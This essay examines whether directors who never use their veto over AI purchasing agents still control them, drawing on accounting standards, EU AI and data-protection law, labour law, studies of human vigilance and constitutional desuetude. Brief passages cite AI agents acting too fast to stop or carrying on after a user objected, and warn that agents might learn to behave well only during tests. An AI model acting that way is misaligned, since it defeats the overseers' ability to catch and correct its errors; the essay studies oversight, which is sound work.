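The standard's history helps explain this choice. The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed how hard it was to tell how exposed companies were to investment vehicles they kept out of their accounts, and the G20 leaders asked for a review of the rules. If owners could keep a subsidiary's debts out of their accounts just by not voting, many would do so.

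The standard-setters also considered treating an investor as in control only if it had an indisputable contractual right to direct the company. Supporters argued that this would require less judgement and give more consistent results. The standard-setters rejected the idea because investors could then ignore companies they controlled in practice, for instance through a large minority stake when the other shares were spread among many holders.

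This approach makes an investor's power depend partly on how many other shareholders usually vote. AASB's *Appendix B*, the Australian edition of the standard's application guidance, gives an example in which an investor holds 35% of the votes and 75% of all votes, including the investor's, have been cast at recent meetings. The investor lacks power because 35 out of 75 is only 47%, even if it has always got its way with other shareholders' support. If turnout fell below 70%, the same 35% would be a majority of the votes cast.

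### Substantive and protective rights

Under IFRS 10, a right counts toward control only if it is *substantive*, which means that its holder has the practical ability to use it when decisions need to be made. The guidance lists barriers that can prevent a holder from using a right, including financial penalties, a lack of necessary information, and the absence of other managers who could take over.

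*Protective* rights don't give power either. They concern fundamental changes or exceptional circumstances, and they guard the holder's interests without letting the holder run the business. Examples are a lender's right to seize assets after missed repayments and investors' right to remove a fund manager only for breach of contract.

IFRS 10 is about investors, so to apply it we have to suppose that the purchasing operation is a separate company. A contractor's AI agents run it, while the directors' firm bears its losses and can cancel its orders. The attentive directors' veto is substantive, and so is the inattentive directors', because they could read the orders if they chose to. In one of the guidance's examples, an investor can appoint and remove a company's managers, and the guidance forbids considering whether the investor has used this right or is likely to.

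The disconnected directors lack the practical ability to cancel anything. The costly company closely matches the guidance's example in which no replacement managers are available, so its veto is probably not substantive. Its directors would use the veto only to avoid losing more than $500,000, so it works much like a protective right, even though the company's rules let them cancel any order for any reason.

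Cancelling orders still falls slightly short of directing purchasing. Under the guidance, a right to block ordinary decisions can prevent someone else from having control, even if its holder can't initiate anything. But a decision-maker that needs approval from a small number of parties is generally their agent, and the powers it exercises for them count as theirs. If the directors' firm also wrote the purchasing policy and could replace the contractor at will, it would almost certainly have control.

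A power can count even if there has never been occasion to use it. The guidance describes a company that only collects money its customers owe. The collecting is routine, and the only decisions that matter are about what to do when a customer defaults. Whoever can make those decisions has power over the company, even if no customer has ever defaulted. This is the best legal precedent for a dormant veto, but it depends on everything else being routine, and purchasing agents that choose among 50 suppliers make decisions that affect the company's returns every day.

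Under IFRS 10, designing a company that runs on "autopilot" is not enough to control it. Some people who commented on a draft of the standard thought it should be enough, since such a company follows its designers' plan. The standard-setters disagreed, because the designers may have no further say once the company exists.

### A stop button as a legal requirement

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They don't have to use any of these powers. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, then with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match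 until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

Deciding whom to dismiss is a high-risk use under the Act, but ordering packaging is not. Suppose the purchasing company's agents also manage its warehouse staff, and each dismissal takes effect after 24 hours unless a director cancels it. The directors have never cancelled one. In the disconnected company, the system doesn't comply with Article 14 because the override doesn't work. In the inattentive company, the system could comply even though nobody is watching. The company might still break Article 26, which requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

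Baum and colleagues distinguish between formally assigning someone an oversight role and that person actually carrying it out. They also argue that laws such as the AI Act rely on models of oversight drawn from systems with identifiable points where a person can step in, which AI agents often lack. In their view, rules that a person sets in advance and keeps revising could arguably satisfy Article 14. Chiodo and colleagues complain that the law takes too little account of how much human roles vary, from someone who can only stop a system to someone who works with it throughout.

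Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses such as managing workers, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

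### When a human reviewer doesn't count

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is stricter about idle overseers. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can usually demand that a human intervene.

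A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. Official guidelines, which the EU's data-protection authorities revised in 2018, rule this out. If someone routinely applies automated results "without any actual influence on the result", the decision still counts as solely automated. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. (How readily people slip into routine approval is a matter for psychology.)

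The requirements about authority, competence and data suggest that a reviewer must exercise judgement but need not use the veto. A reading on which directors who have never reversed a dismissal have had no actual influence would be too strict, because it would require a reviewer to overturn some good decisions to prove that the review was real. The attentive directors could therefore pass the test after two years without a cancellation, but they would need records of what they had read and why they had agreed, since the log of cancellations would not show that they had exercised judgement. The inattentive directors would fail because they reviewed nothing, and the disconnected directors would fail because they could not have changed the result.

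In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice considered what happens when the human belongs to a different organization. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain its score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, arguing that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

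The court ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. Otherwise there could be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The lender's freedom to ignore the score did not prevent SCHUFA's calculation from being the decision.

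Directors who confirmed every dismissal their agents recommended could be in a similar position to the lender. However, the ruling is about reliance, which is different from agreement. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. That pattern suggests heavy reliance but can't prove it, because independent reviewers would also agree with good recommendations almost every time.

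### Employers who could have stepped in

American labour law has changed several times on whether unused control can make a company a "joint employer" of workers whom another firm employs. A joint employer may have to bargain with the workers' union and can be liable for breaches of labour law. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces this law for most private companies, decides what counts as joint employment.

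In *Browning-Ferris* (2015), a recycling company used workers from a staffing agency under a contract that let it reject any of them for any reason. The NLRB ruled that the company was a joint employer and said that a company would no longer need to have exercised its authority to count as one. The company had used some of its powers, so the outcome did not depend on a completely dormant veto. A federal appeals court agreed in 2018 that unused authority was relevant, but left open whether it could be enough by itself.

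The NLRB reversed its position in 2020. James and Blakely (2026), in *NLRB Withdraws 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard in "Ministerial" Action*, explain that a joint employer must now possess and exercise "substantial direct and immediate control" over matters such as wages, hiring or discipline. Authority that a company has reserved but never used can reinforce evidence of actual control but can't replace it. Even occasional use isn't enough. A company exercises direct control when it decides which workers to dismiss, but not when it reports a worker's misconduct to the staffing agency.

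A 2023 rule would have returned to the *Browning-Ferris* approach, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down as arbitrary in March 2024, before it took effect (James and Blakely). In February 2026 the NLRB formally restored the 2020 rule. Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule* (2026) said this made no practical difference because the 2020 rule already applied.

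The Service Employees International Union is challenging the 2020 rule in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. The law firm Fox Rothschild thinks a ruling could fundamentally change who counts as a joint employer. But the court may never decide whether the rule is lawful, because the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies argue that the case belongs in a district court.

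Congress may act first. Henderson (2026) reported in *American Franchise Act Passes House* that on December 2, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 231 to 187 for a bill that would make franchise brands joint employers only if they directly controlled wages, hiring and discipline. The bill is not yet law, so as of early December 2026 the 2020 rule still applies, and unused control does not make a company a joint employer.

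Suppose a staffing agency employs the purchasing company's warehouse workers and manages them with its own AI agents. The purchasing company's directors may reject any worker but never have. Their company is not a joint employer under the 2020 rule, though it might have been under *Browning-Ferris*. The answer would probably change if the purchasing company's own agents set the workers' shifts and chose whom to dismiss, because the company would then be exercising control every day through its agents, even if no director ever intervened.

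### Why the answers differ

The table shows whether the directors' unused veto would count under each test, using the adapted versions of the example.

| Company | IFRS 10: a substantive right? | AI Act, Article 14: a working override? | GDPR, Article 22: real human involvement? | 2020 rule: exercised control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Inattentive | Yes | Yes | No | No |
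| Disconnected | No | No | No | No |
| Costly | Probably not | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |

Much of the disagreement comes from what companies have to gain by claiming or denying control. A company whose subsidiary is deep in debt would like to deny controlling it, so the accounting rules count powers the company hasn't used. Data-protection authorities disregard humans who only approve what the computer proposes, because a company that automates decisions about people would like to claim that a human is in control. The AI Act has a different purpose. It requires a way to intervene before anything goes wrong, when there may be no past interventions to examine.

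By the same reasoning, labour law should count unused power, because a company that doesn't want to bargain with a union will deny being the employer. The objection is that ordinary customers also reserve some say over a contractor's work, and it seems excessive to give them an employer's duties if they have never managed the workers. A labour rule could avoid this by counting reserved powers over pay and dismissal but ignoring rights that are only protective. Under the IFRS 10 guidance, for example, a franchisor's rights over its franchisees are often only protective, because they exist to safeguard the brand.

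Each test has its own purpose, so a company can pass one without having control in the ordinary sense. It makes sense that the inattentive directors can't keep debts out of their firm's accounts by not reading the orders. This is a reason to make the firm report the debts, but it doesn't show that anyone would have stopped the bankrupt packaging supplier. The 2020 rule is even less useful for judging control, because it produces the same result for directors who read every order and directors who read none.

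IFRS 10, Article 14 and the GDPR guidelines were written for very different purposes, so their agreement is better evidence. None of them requires the holder of a power to have overruled anybody, but all three require that the power would work in practice, so the disconnected company fails all three. They differ over whether the holder must also be paying attention. The GDPR guidelines, which have to distinguish real reviewers from token ones, come closest to requiring this.

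## Whether people lose the ability to use a veto they never use

The directors can stop a bad order only if they notice it, judge it correctly, are willing to cancel it and do so in time. They can meet all four conditions when the company starts using the agents and no longer meet them two years later, even if the rules stay the same.

As before, *r*, the probability of stopping a bad order, is the product of four probabilities, so 90% for each gives about 66%. Now suppose that two quiet years have made the directors less careful. They skim the orders on their phones and notice half of the bad ones. They have lost touch with the packaging market, so they recognise only 80% of those as bad. Cancelling has come to feel like making a fuss, and they go through with it 60% of the time. Of their attempts, 90% work and beat the deadline. Then

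*r* = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.22.

About 78% of bad orders now go through, up from 34%, although the directors have the same button and the same rights.

In this calculation, improving noticing would help most. Returning it to 90% would raise *r* to 39%, whereas making every cancellation succeed in time would raise it only to 24%. These numbers are invented, but there is real evidence on each of the four problems.

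### Looking for something that is almost never there

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a target. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), the usual explanation is that people who rarely see a target become more reluctant to report one and give up sooner on pictures that seem to contain none.

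Bad orders may be far rarer than one in 100. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 kinds of illegal item appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted only 27% of these, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

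Mitroff suggests that searchers track how often each kind of target appears and put less effort into finding the rare kinds. If so, directors who cancelled a duplicate order every week might still be poor at spotting a supplier about to go bankrupt, because they would have practice only with duplicates.

So *r* can fall because the agents improve. Suppose one order in 50 is bad, the directors notice 92% of the bad ones, and the other three probabilities are each 90%. In a month of 10,000 orders, 200 are bad and about 66 of those go through. If the agents improve until only one order in 1,000 is bad, and noticing falls to 27%, then ten orders are bad and about eight go through. The company is much better off, but the agents make 20 times fewer bad orders and the number that go through has fallen only about eightfold, because the directors now stop only a fifth of them. Reading purchase orders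 is unlike playing a luggage game, so the exact figures are only illustrative.

Other evidence suggests the problem is less severe. Some misses happen because people respond too quickly, and they can catch these mistakes if they are allowed to correct their last answer. The directors have 24 hours to change their minds, far longer than a player gets. Cox also discusses an opposite tendency, called prevalence-induced concept change, in which people who see fewer clear examples of something start to count milder ones. Directors affected in this way might become stricter as the agents improved, but it would be unsafe to rely on this when a director has to read 110 orders a day.

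The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the work of supervising a machine into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Baum and colleagues consider monitoring the hardest of these to keep doing well, because people's attention drifts and they get used to anomalies.

### Trusting work that looks finished

A director who checks an order carefully may still accept it because the agents seem competent. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who used an AI agent to write short computer programs. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a mistake that an automatic check caught in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

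Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the program was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but people who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

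A record of the participants' clicks and typing would have been a poor guide to who was paying attention. On tasks where they fixed the defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They were probably reading. This is a problem for a company that wants to prove its reviewers are doing their job, because the best reviewing may produce the least recorded activity.

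A larger experiment by Anthropic comes closer to the purchasing example. Its coding tool, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

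Those percentages combine noticing, judging and willingness to act. If each were 90% likely, people would have refused 73% of the commands. The testers had less at stake than the directors because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to justify automating routine approvals, so it had an interest in a low figure. Even so, adjusting for these factors probably wouldn't raise 13.6% to a reassuring level.

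Relying on a machine that is much better at the task can be rational, as in Douer and Meyer's model. But the directors keep a veto to stop the agents' mistakes, and a habit of agreeing, which serves them well on most orders, would lead them to approve those mistakes too.

### Does skill fade?

The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that overseeing agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. There is much less direct evidence of lost skill than the popularity of the idea suggests.

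The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software for spotting growths. Doctors then used the software in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

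The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a real loss of skill within three months would be alarming.

But this was an observational study, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,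 adds that Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which could have had a large effect.

In the later period of the study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors who had the software switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below their earlier rate of 28.4% without it. A loss of skill that the software only partly made up for could explain this. A change in patients or workload would explain it at least as well, although the researchers did adjust for age and sex.

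A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

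| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first stage and the last. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but they showed no clear lasting improvement. The trial was small and could have missed a moderate effect. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

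Other assessments also count against a firm conclusion. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence that AI had reduced clinicians' skills in only one study, the Polish one.

It is therefore uncertain whether a few months of working with AI makes experienced doctors worse. But the doctors in these studies were still doing colonoscopies themselves, whereas the directors have bought nothing for two years. The attentive directors read orders every day, which keeps up some of the skill they need. The inattentive ones get no practice, and nobody has studied people in their position for that long.

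### Willingness and time

People sometimes approve things they suspect they should question. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, those who found monitoring an agent more demanding also agreed more strongly that they approved code they didn't fully understand. The workload could plausibly have led to the approvals, but the survey can't show that it did. One of 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described knowingly accepting unchecked work, and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness.

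People may stay willing to object when objecting is easy and normal. In the real programming sessions recorded in *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted the agent or pushed back against its work on about half of their prompts. Even people who left all of the coding to the agent pushed back often. Most of these objections came after the agent had finished and required no more than typing a sentence, whereas the directors of the company with the costly veto would have to halt the business.

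The last condition is acting in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies ways people and agents fail each other, includes cases where agents completed important actions faster than anyone could react, or without pausing for approval. It also covers failed attempts to intervene. Among the incidents with less autonomous agents, the most common such failure, in 25 of 42 cases, was an agent that carried on or made things worse after the user objected.

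The purchasing directors have 24 hours to veto an order, which is too short if they read new orders only at 9 a.m. from Monday to Friday. Orders placed between Friday's reading and 9 a.m. on Sunday would become final before anybody read them. If the agents buy at a steady rate all week, that is two-sevenths of all orders, which limits *r* to 71% even for directors who never make a mistake. A 72-hour window would solve this, and so would a right to return goods. Developers seem to appreciate such arrangements. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 59% of the responses about what would make developers grant an agent more autonomy mentioned limits on the agent, a clear view of its work or a way to undo it.

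### Experienced users of AI agents

Some data on Claude Code suggest that supervisors do not simply become passive. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the tool act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions, according to Anthropic's own account, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

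Anthropic explains this as a change of strategy. Beginners tend to approve each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a reason to. This resembles the move from approving orders to holding a veto, and it suggests that people who approve less can still be supervising.

The figures don't show whether the experienced users supervise well. A user may interrupt because they caught a mistake, or only because they changed their mind. People who stay for hundreds of sessions also differ from those who try the tool and leave. Somebody who interrupts one turn in 11 uses their power regularly, so we can't learn from these data what happens to a person who hasn't used it for two years.

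In Anthropic's later figures, users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most commands are probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. But people probably also think harder about plans, because they see fewer of them and each one matters more. The purchasing directors might accomplish more by reviewing a monthly list of proposed suppliers than by reading 330 orders a day, provided they could still veto individual orders that went wrong.

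### What an outsider can learn from silence

An investor who sees that the directors have cancelled no orders might want to know whether their veto still works. The expected number of cancellations in *N* orders is *N* × *p* × *r*, where *p* is again the share of orders that are bad. If bad orders arise independently, the probability of no cancellations is about e^(−*Npr*). The table uses an *r* of 66%.

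| Share of orders that are bad | Cancellations expected in a month | Chance of none in a month | Chance of none in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.6 | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.66 | 52% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.066 | 94% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0066 | 99% | 85% |

A single month without a cancellation is strong evidence that the veto isn't working if one order in 1,000 is bad, but almost no evidence if one in 100,000 is bad, because then even a working veto would usually produce no cancellations in a month.

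Suppose the investor initially thinks the directors are equally likely to be attentive, with an *r* of 66%, or inattentive, with an *r* of zero. After one quiet month, the probability that they are attentive falls to about 0.1% if one order in 1,000 is bad, but only to 48% if one in 100,000 is. After two quiet years, it falls to 17% even at the lower rate. Silence can never raise this probability above its starting value, because inattentive directors are always silent.

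The investor usually knows neither *p* nor *r*, but an audit of old orders would help. If the auditors concluded that one order in 10,000 had been bad, there would have been about 24 bad orders in two years, and the directors would be unlikely to have missed all of them if *r* were above 12%. The investor can also learn about *r* from losses. If unpaid refunds and missing deliveries reveal five bad orders, and the directors cancelled none of them, then *r* is unlikely to be above about 45%. The investor doesn't need to know how many other bad orders there were to conclude this.

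The assumption that bad orders arise independently could also be very wrong. One faulty software update might produce 500 of them in a morning, and two years without incident would be very weak evidence about the chance of such an update.

### Planted orders and drills

The direct way to measure *r* is to plant fake bad orders among those the directors see. If one order in 100,000 were bad, they would wait nearly 17 years to see 20 real ones, but somebody could plant 20 fake ones within a month. If the directors caught 13 of them, the best estimate of *r* for that kind of order would be 65%, with a plausible range of about 43% to 82%. That range is wide, but far narrower than the one after two years without a veto.

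Airport security is the best-known user of this method. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted the weapons. Anthropic's experiment similarly changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous could run when a tester approved it. The purchasing company could likewise show the directors an order that it never sends to a supplier.

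Planted orders might also keep the directors alert by making bad orders less rare. If the luggage game's results apply here, planted orders would have to make up more than 1% of the total, or about one a day for each director, which seems manageable. But searchers seem to respond to how often each kind of target appears, so each kind of bad order might need its own 1%. With ten kinds, the company would need 1,000 fake orders a month, and the directors would spend nearly 17 hours reading them.

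It isn't clear how long the benefit of a test lasts. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one out of 11 when they had done one correct task in between. An annual exercise would be useless if alertness faded that fast, but 11 cases from six people are weak evidence that it does. More encouragingly, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had actually performed. They had also had more practice by then, and there was no comparison group without this feedback. Still, it seems sensible to tell directors promptly which planted orders they missed.

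Some of the planted orders should be hard to spot, and the agents shouldn't know which orders are fake, or they could learn to behave well only during tests.

A fake order that exists only on a screen can't show whether a cancellation would work, since there is nothing to cancel. To test that, the company needs a drill in which a director cancels a real order, by arrangement with the supplier, and then checks that the bank held the payment. One drill would reveal the disconnected company's broken button. In the costly company, a drill would require staff to take over the purchasing by hand. If the directors refuse to hold one because it would cost $500,000, their refusal suggests that the expense might also stop them from using the veto.

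Mitchell and colleagues recommend broader measures: rotating overseers so that nobody watches for too long, training them to recognise fatigue, and preserving their knowledge of the work. The directors could take turns reading orders and spend a day each month choosing suppliers without the agents. These proposals are reasonable, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues for them without testing them. The company must also pay people to practise work that the agents do better, which grows more annoying as the agents improve.

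### Is a practised veto still dormant?

Suppose the directors catch most of the planted orders and cancel a real order in a drill every three months, but have never overruled the agents in earnest. It seems right to call their veto dormant, even though they use it often. They haven't used it for its purpose, since the planted orders aren't decisions by the agents and the directors have no objection to the orders they cancel in drills.

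What practice changes is whether the veto would work, and dormancy was never a good measure of that. The attentive directors' veto is as dormant as the inattentive directors'. (Whether exercises are enough to keep an institution's power from lapsing through custom or dependence is a separate matter.)

Practice also changes what the company can infer from a lack of real cancellations. If the company estimates from planted orders that *r* is 66%, two years without a real cancellation suggest that the agents place fewer than one bad order in about 53,000, at least of the kinds the company has planted.

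## Whether unused powers lapse in institutions

Directors who stay alert and practiced may still be unable to use their veto, because other people no longer accept it or have arranged the business on the assumption that it won't be used. *Desuetude* is the loss of a law's or power's force through long disuse, and legal systems differ on whether this can happen.

Scottish courts can treat an act from before the 1707 union with England as no longer in force if people have long ignored it and a contrary practice has replaced it. English courts do not recognize this rule. In 1818 Abraham Thornton, facing a private prosecution by a murder victim's brother, demanded trial by combat. Nobody had fought such a trial in England for centuries, but the judges upheld his right to one because Parliament had never abolished it. The brother declined to fight, Thornton went free, and Parliament abolished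 trial by combat the next year.

A constitutional power can also lose its force while remaining in the written text. Albert, in *Los métodos de la reforma informal*, defines constitutional desuetude as what happens when a written rule stops binding political actors because they have consciously left it unused for a long time and publicly repudiated it. Forgetting about a power does not meet this definition, so the inattentive directors still have their veto, but directors who kept announcing that they never interfere with the agents might be losing theirs.

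Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, described how powers lapse through disuse in "The Atrophy of Constitutional Powers" (2012). When officials leave a power unused for years, other people come to expect that it will stay unused, and using it then looks illegitimate even though the law hasn't changed. Fear of that reaction can give officials another reason not to use the power.

An expectation is weaker than an obligation. Presidents pardon a turkey every Thanksgiving, but Vermeule (2013) remarks in *Conventions in Court* that no sensible person would be outraged if a president stopped. He reserves the word "convention" for unwritten rules that people follow because they feel bound to. Some fear retaliation or public anger, and others sincerely believe that breaking the rule would be wrong. In extreme cases, it doesn't occur to them that they could break it. An outsider can hardly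 tell these motives apart, because someone who only fears the consequences will usually claim to be acting on principle.

### Two powers that faded and one that did not

No bill becomes law in Britain without the monarch's assent. The last monarch to refuse it was Queen Anne, who in 1708, on her ministers' advice, rejected a bill to arm a militia in Scotland after news that a French fleet was heading there. The legal power remains, but by convention the monarch acts only on ministers' advice, a rule Vermeule uses as one of his main examples of a convention. He quotes Commonwealth lawyers' term for breaking such a rule, "legal but unconstitutional", which would describe a king rejecting a bill on his own judgement.

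In Canada, the federal government can annul a provincial law within a year of receiving it. According to ABlawg (2024), a law blog, the government annulled 65 laws between 1867 and 1896, 31 between 1896 and 1920, and 16 between 1920 and 1943. It has annulled none since. But the power had survived an earlier period of disuse. In 1937 the government used it against several Alberta laws after more than a decade without using it, and the following year the Supreme Court of Canada advised that it was still fully in force.

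A British minister had more success with a power that nobody had used before. Section 35 of the Scotland Act 1998 lets the Secretary of State for Scotland, a UK minister, stop a Scottish bill from going for royal assent, as SPICe Spotlight's *Scotland Act 1998 Section 35* (2023) explains. The power covers even bills that the Scottish Parliament has authority to pass, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Holyrood's Gender Bill blocked on two grounds* (2023).

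On December 22, 2022, the Scottish Parliament voted 86 to 39 for a bill that would make it easier for people to change their legal gender. The Secretary of State, Alister Jack, blocked it on January 17, 2023, nearly 24 years after the parliament first met. Scottish Trans' *Gender Recognition Reform (Scotland) Bill and the Section 35 order* records that the Scottish government got permission to challenge him in court. A judge rejected the challenge in December 2023, the government did not appeal, and the bill never became law.

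### What separates the cases

Time is part of the explanation. Twenty-four years is short compared with the eight decades since Canada's government last annulled a provincial law, or the three centuries since the last royal veto, under Queen Anne. But another Canadian power suggests time isn't decisive. The "notwithstanding clause" of Canada's 1982 Charter of Rights lets a legislature shield a law from some Charter rights. Albert, in *The Reincarnation of the Notwithstanding Clause*, described the clause as in a "constitutional purgatory" between illegitimacy and lapse through disuse. Quebec nevertheless used it in 2019 for a law that bars many public employees from wearing religious symbols, and several other provinces have used it since.

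It also matters whether the holder has had occasion to use the power. Double Aspect's *Constitutional Job Placement* (2014) suggests that courts may never have enforced some constitutional rules simply because almost nobody breaks them. A post on another law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, makes a similar point about legislatures, which may leave something unregulated because they see no problem with it or have other priorities. Few Scottish bills may have met the conditions of section 35 before 2022. Canadian governments, by contrast, have knowingly let stand provincial laws they disliked, including Quebec's law on religious symbols.

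The UK government had also maintained its claim to the power. The Ferret, a Scottish investigative outlet, reports that a 2012 agreement with the devolved governments described powers like section 35 as "a matter of last resort". This wording implied that the power would rarely be used, but not that it had lapsed.

The rules also made Jack's decision easier to defend. The Institute for Government's *The use of Section 35 of the Scotland Act* explains that the minister must act within four weeks of the bill's passing and give reasons. Opponents could attack his reasons, but it was harder to accuse him of inventing a power. He also answered to an elected parliament, whereas a king who rejected a bill would be putting his own judgement above that of elected representatives.

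These explanations come after the fact, and a handful of cases can't show which of them mattered most. But they suggest that of two boards that have never cancelled an order, one may be more likely to lose its veto than the other. A board whose directors read 240,000 sound orders and let them stand had no reason to use its veto. If 24 of the orders were bad, and the directors recognised them but let them stand because "we don't interfere", the board has started a custom of not using it. The first board could protect its veto with little effort by stating in the purchasing policy which kinds of orders it will cancel and promising to give reasons when it does.

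### Whether silence can give a power away

Saikrishna Prakash, a law professor at the University of Virginia, denies that officials can lose a constitutional power by neglecting it. He argues that powers belong to the office and that its temporary holders can't give them away. If a president pardoned no one for an entire term, the next president would still have the same power to pardon. Prakash applies this to duties too. Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment requires Congress to reduce the representation of states that deny men the vote. Congress has never done so, but he holds that the requirement still stands.

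The same reasoning applies to a company. Its directors hold the veto on behalf of the shareholders, so even if one board doesn't use it for two years, the next board should still be able to.

In *Constitution by Convention*, Issacharoff and Morrison take the view Prakash was answering, that long-settled practice helps determine what the law is and sometimes settles the matter. Bradley and Morrison (2012), in *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers*, distinguish several ways silence might have this effect. If Congress doesn't object when presidents repeatedly do something, its silence may show that it thinks the practice is lawful, or at least workable. Or the silence may amount to a waiver, whatever Congress thinks. They compare this to the rule that someone who openly occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner, because by then people have come to rely on the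 arrangement.

Bradley and Morrison are wary of these inferences, especially about Congress. The inferences assume that each branch of government defends its own powers, as James Madison hoped. But a member of Congress who fights for its authority bears the full burden of the fight and gets only a small share of the benefit. Many members also care more about their party than about Congress as an institution, and a law to restrain the president usually needs the president's signature. So Congress may stay silent about a practice without agreeing to it. They think silence is better evidence of consent if both political parties have accepted the practice over a long period, or if the president is the one who stayed silent, since the president can act alone.

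Much of this applies to a board. Ana may want to cancel an order when Ben and Carla would rather avoid a row with the chief executive. If she objects, she takes all the blame, while most of the saving goes to the shareholders. An outsider shouldn't conclude from her silence that she has given up the right to object.

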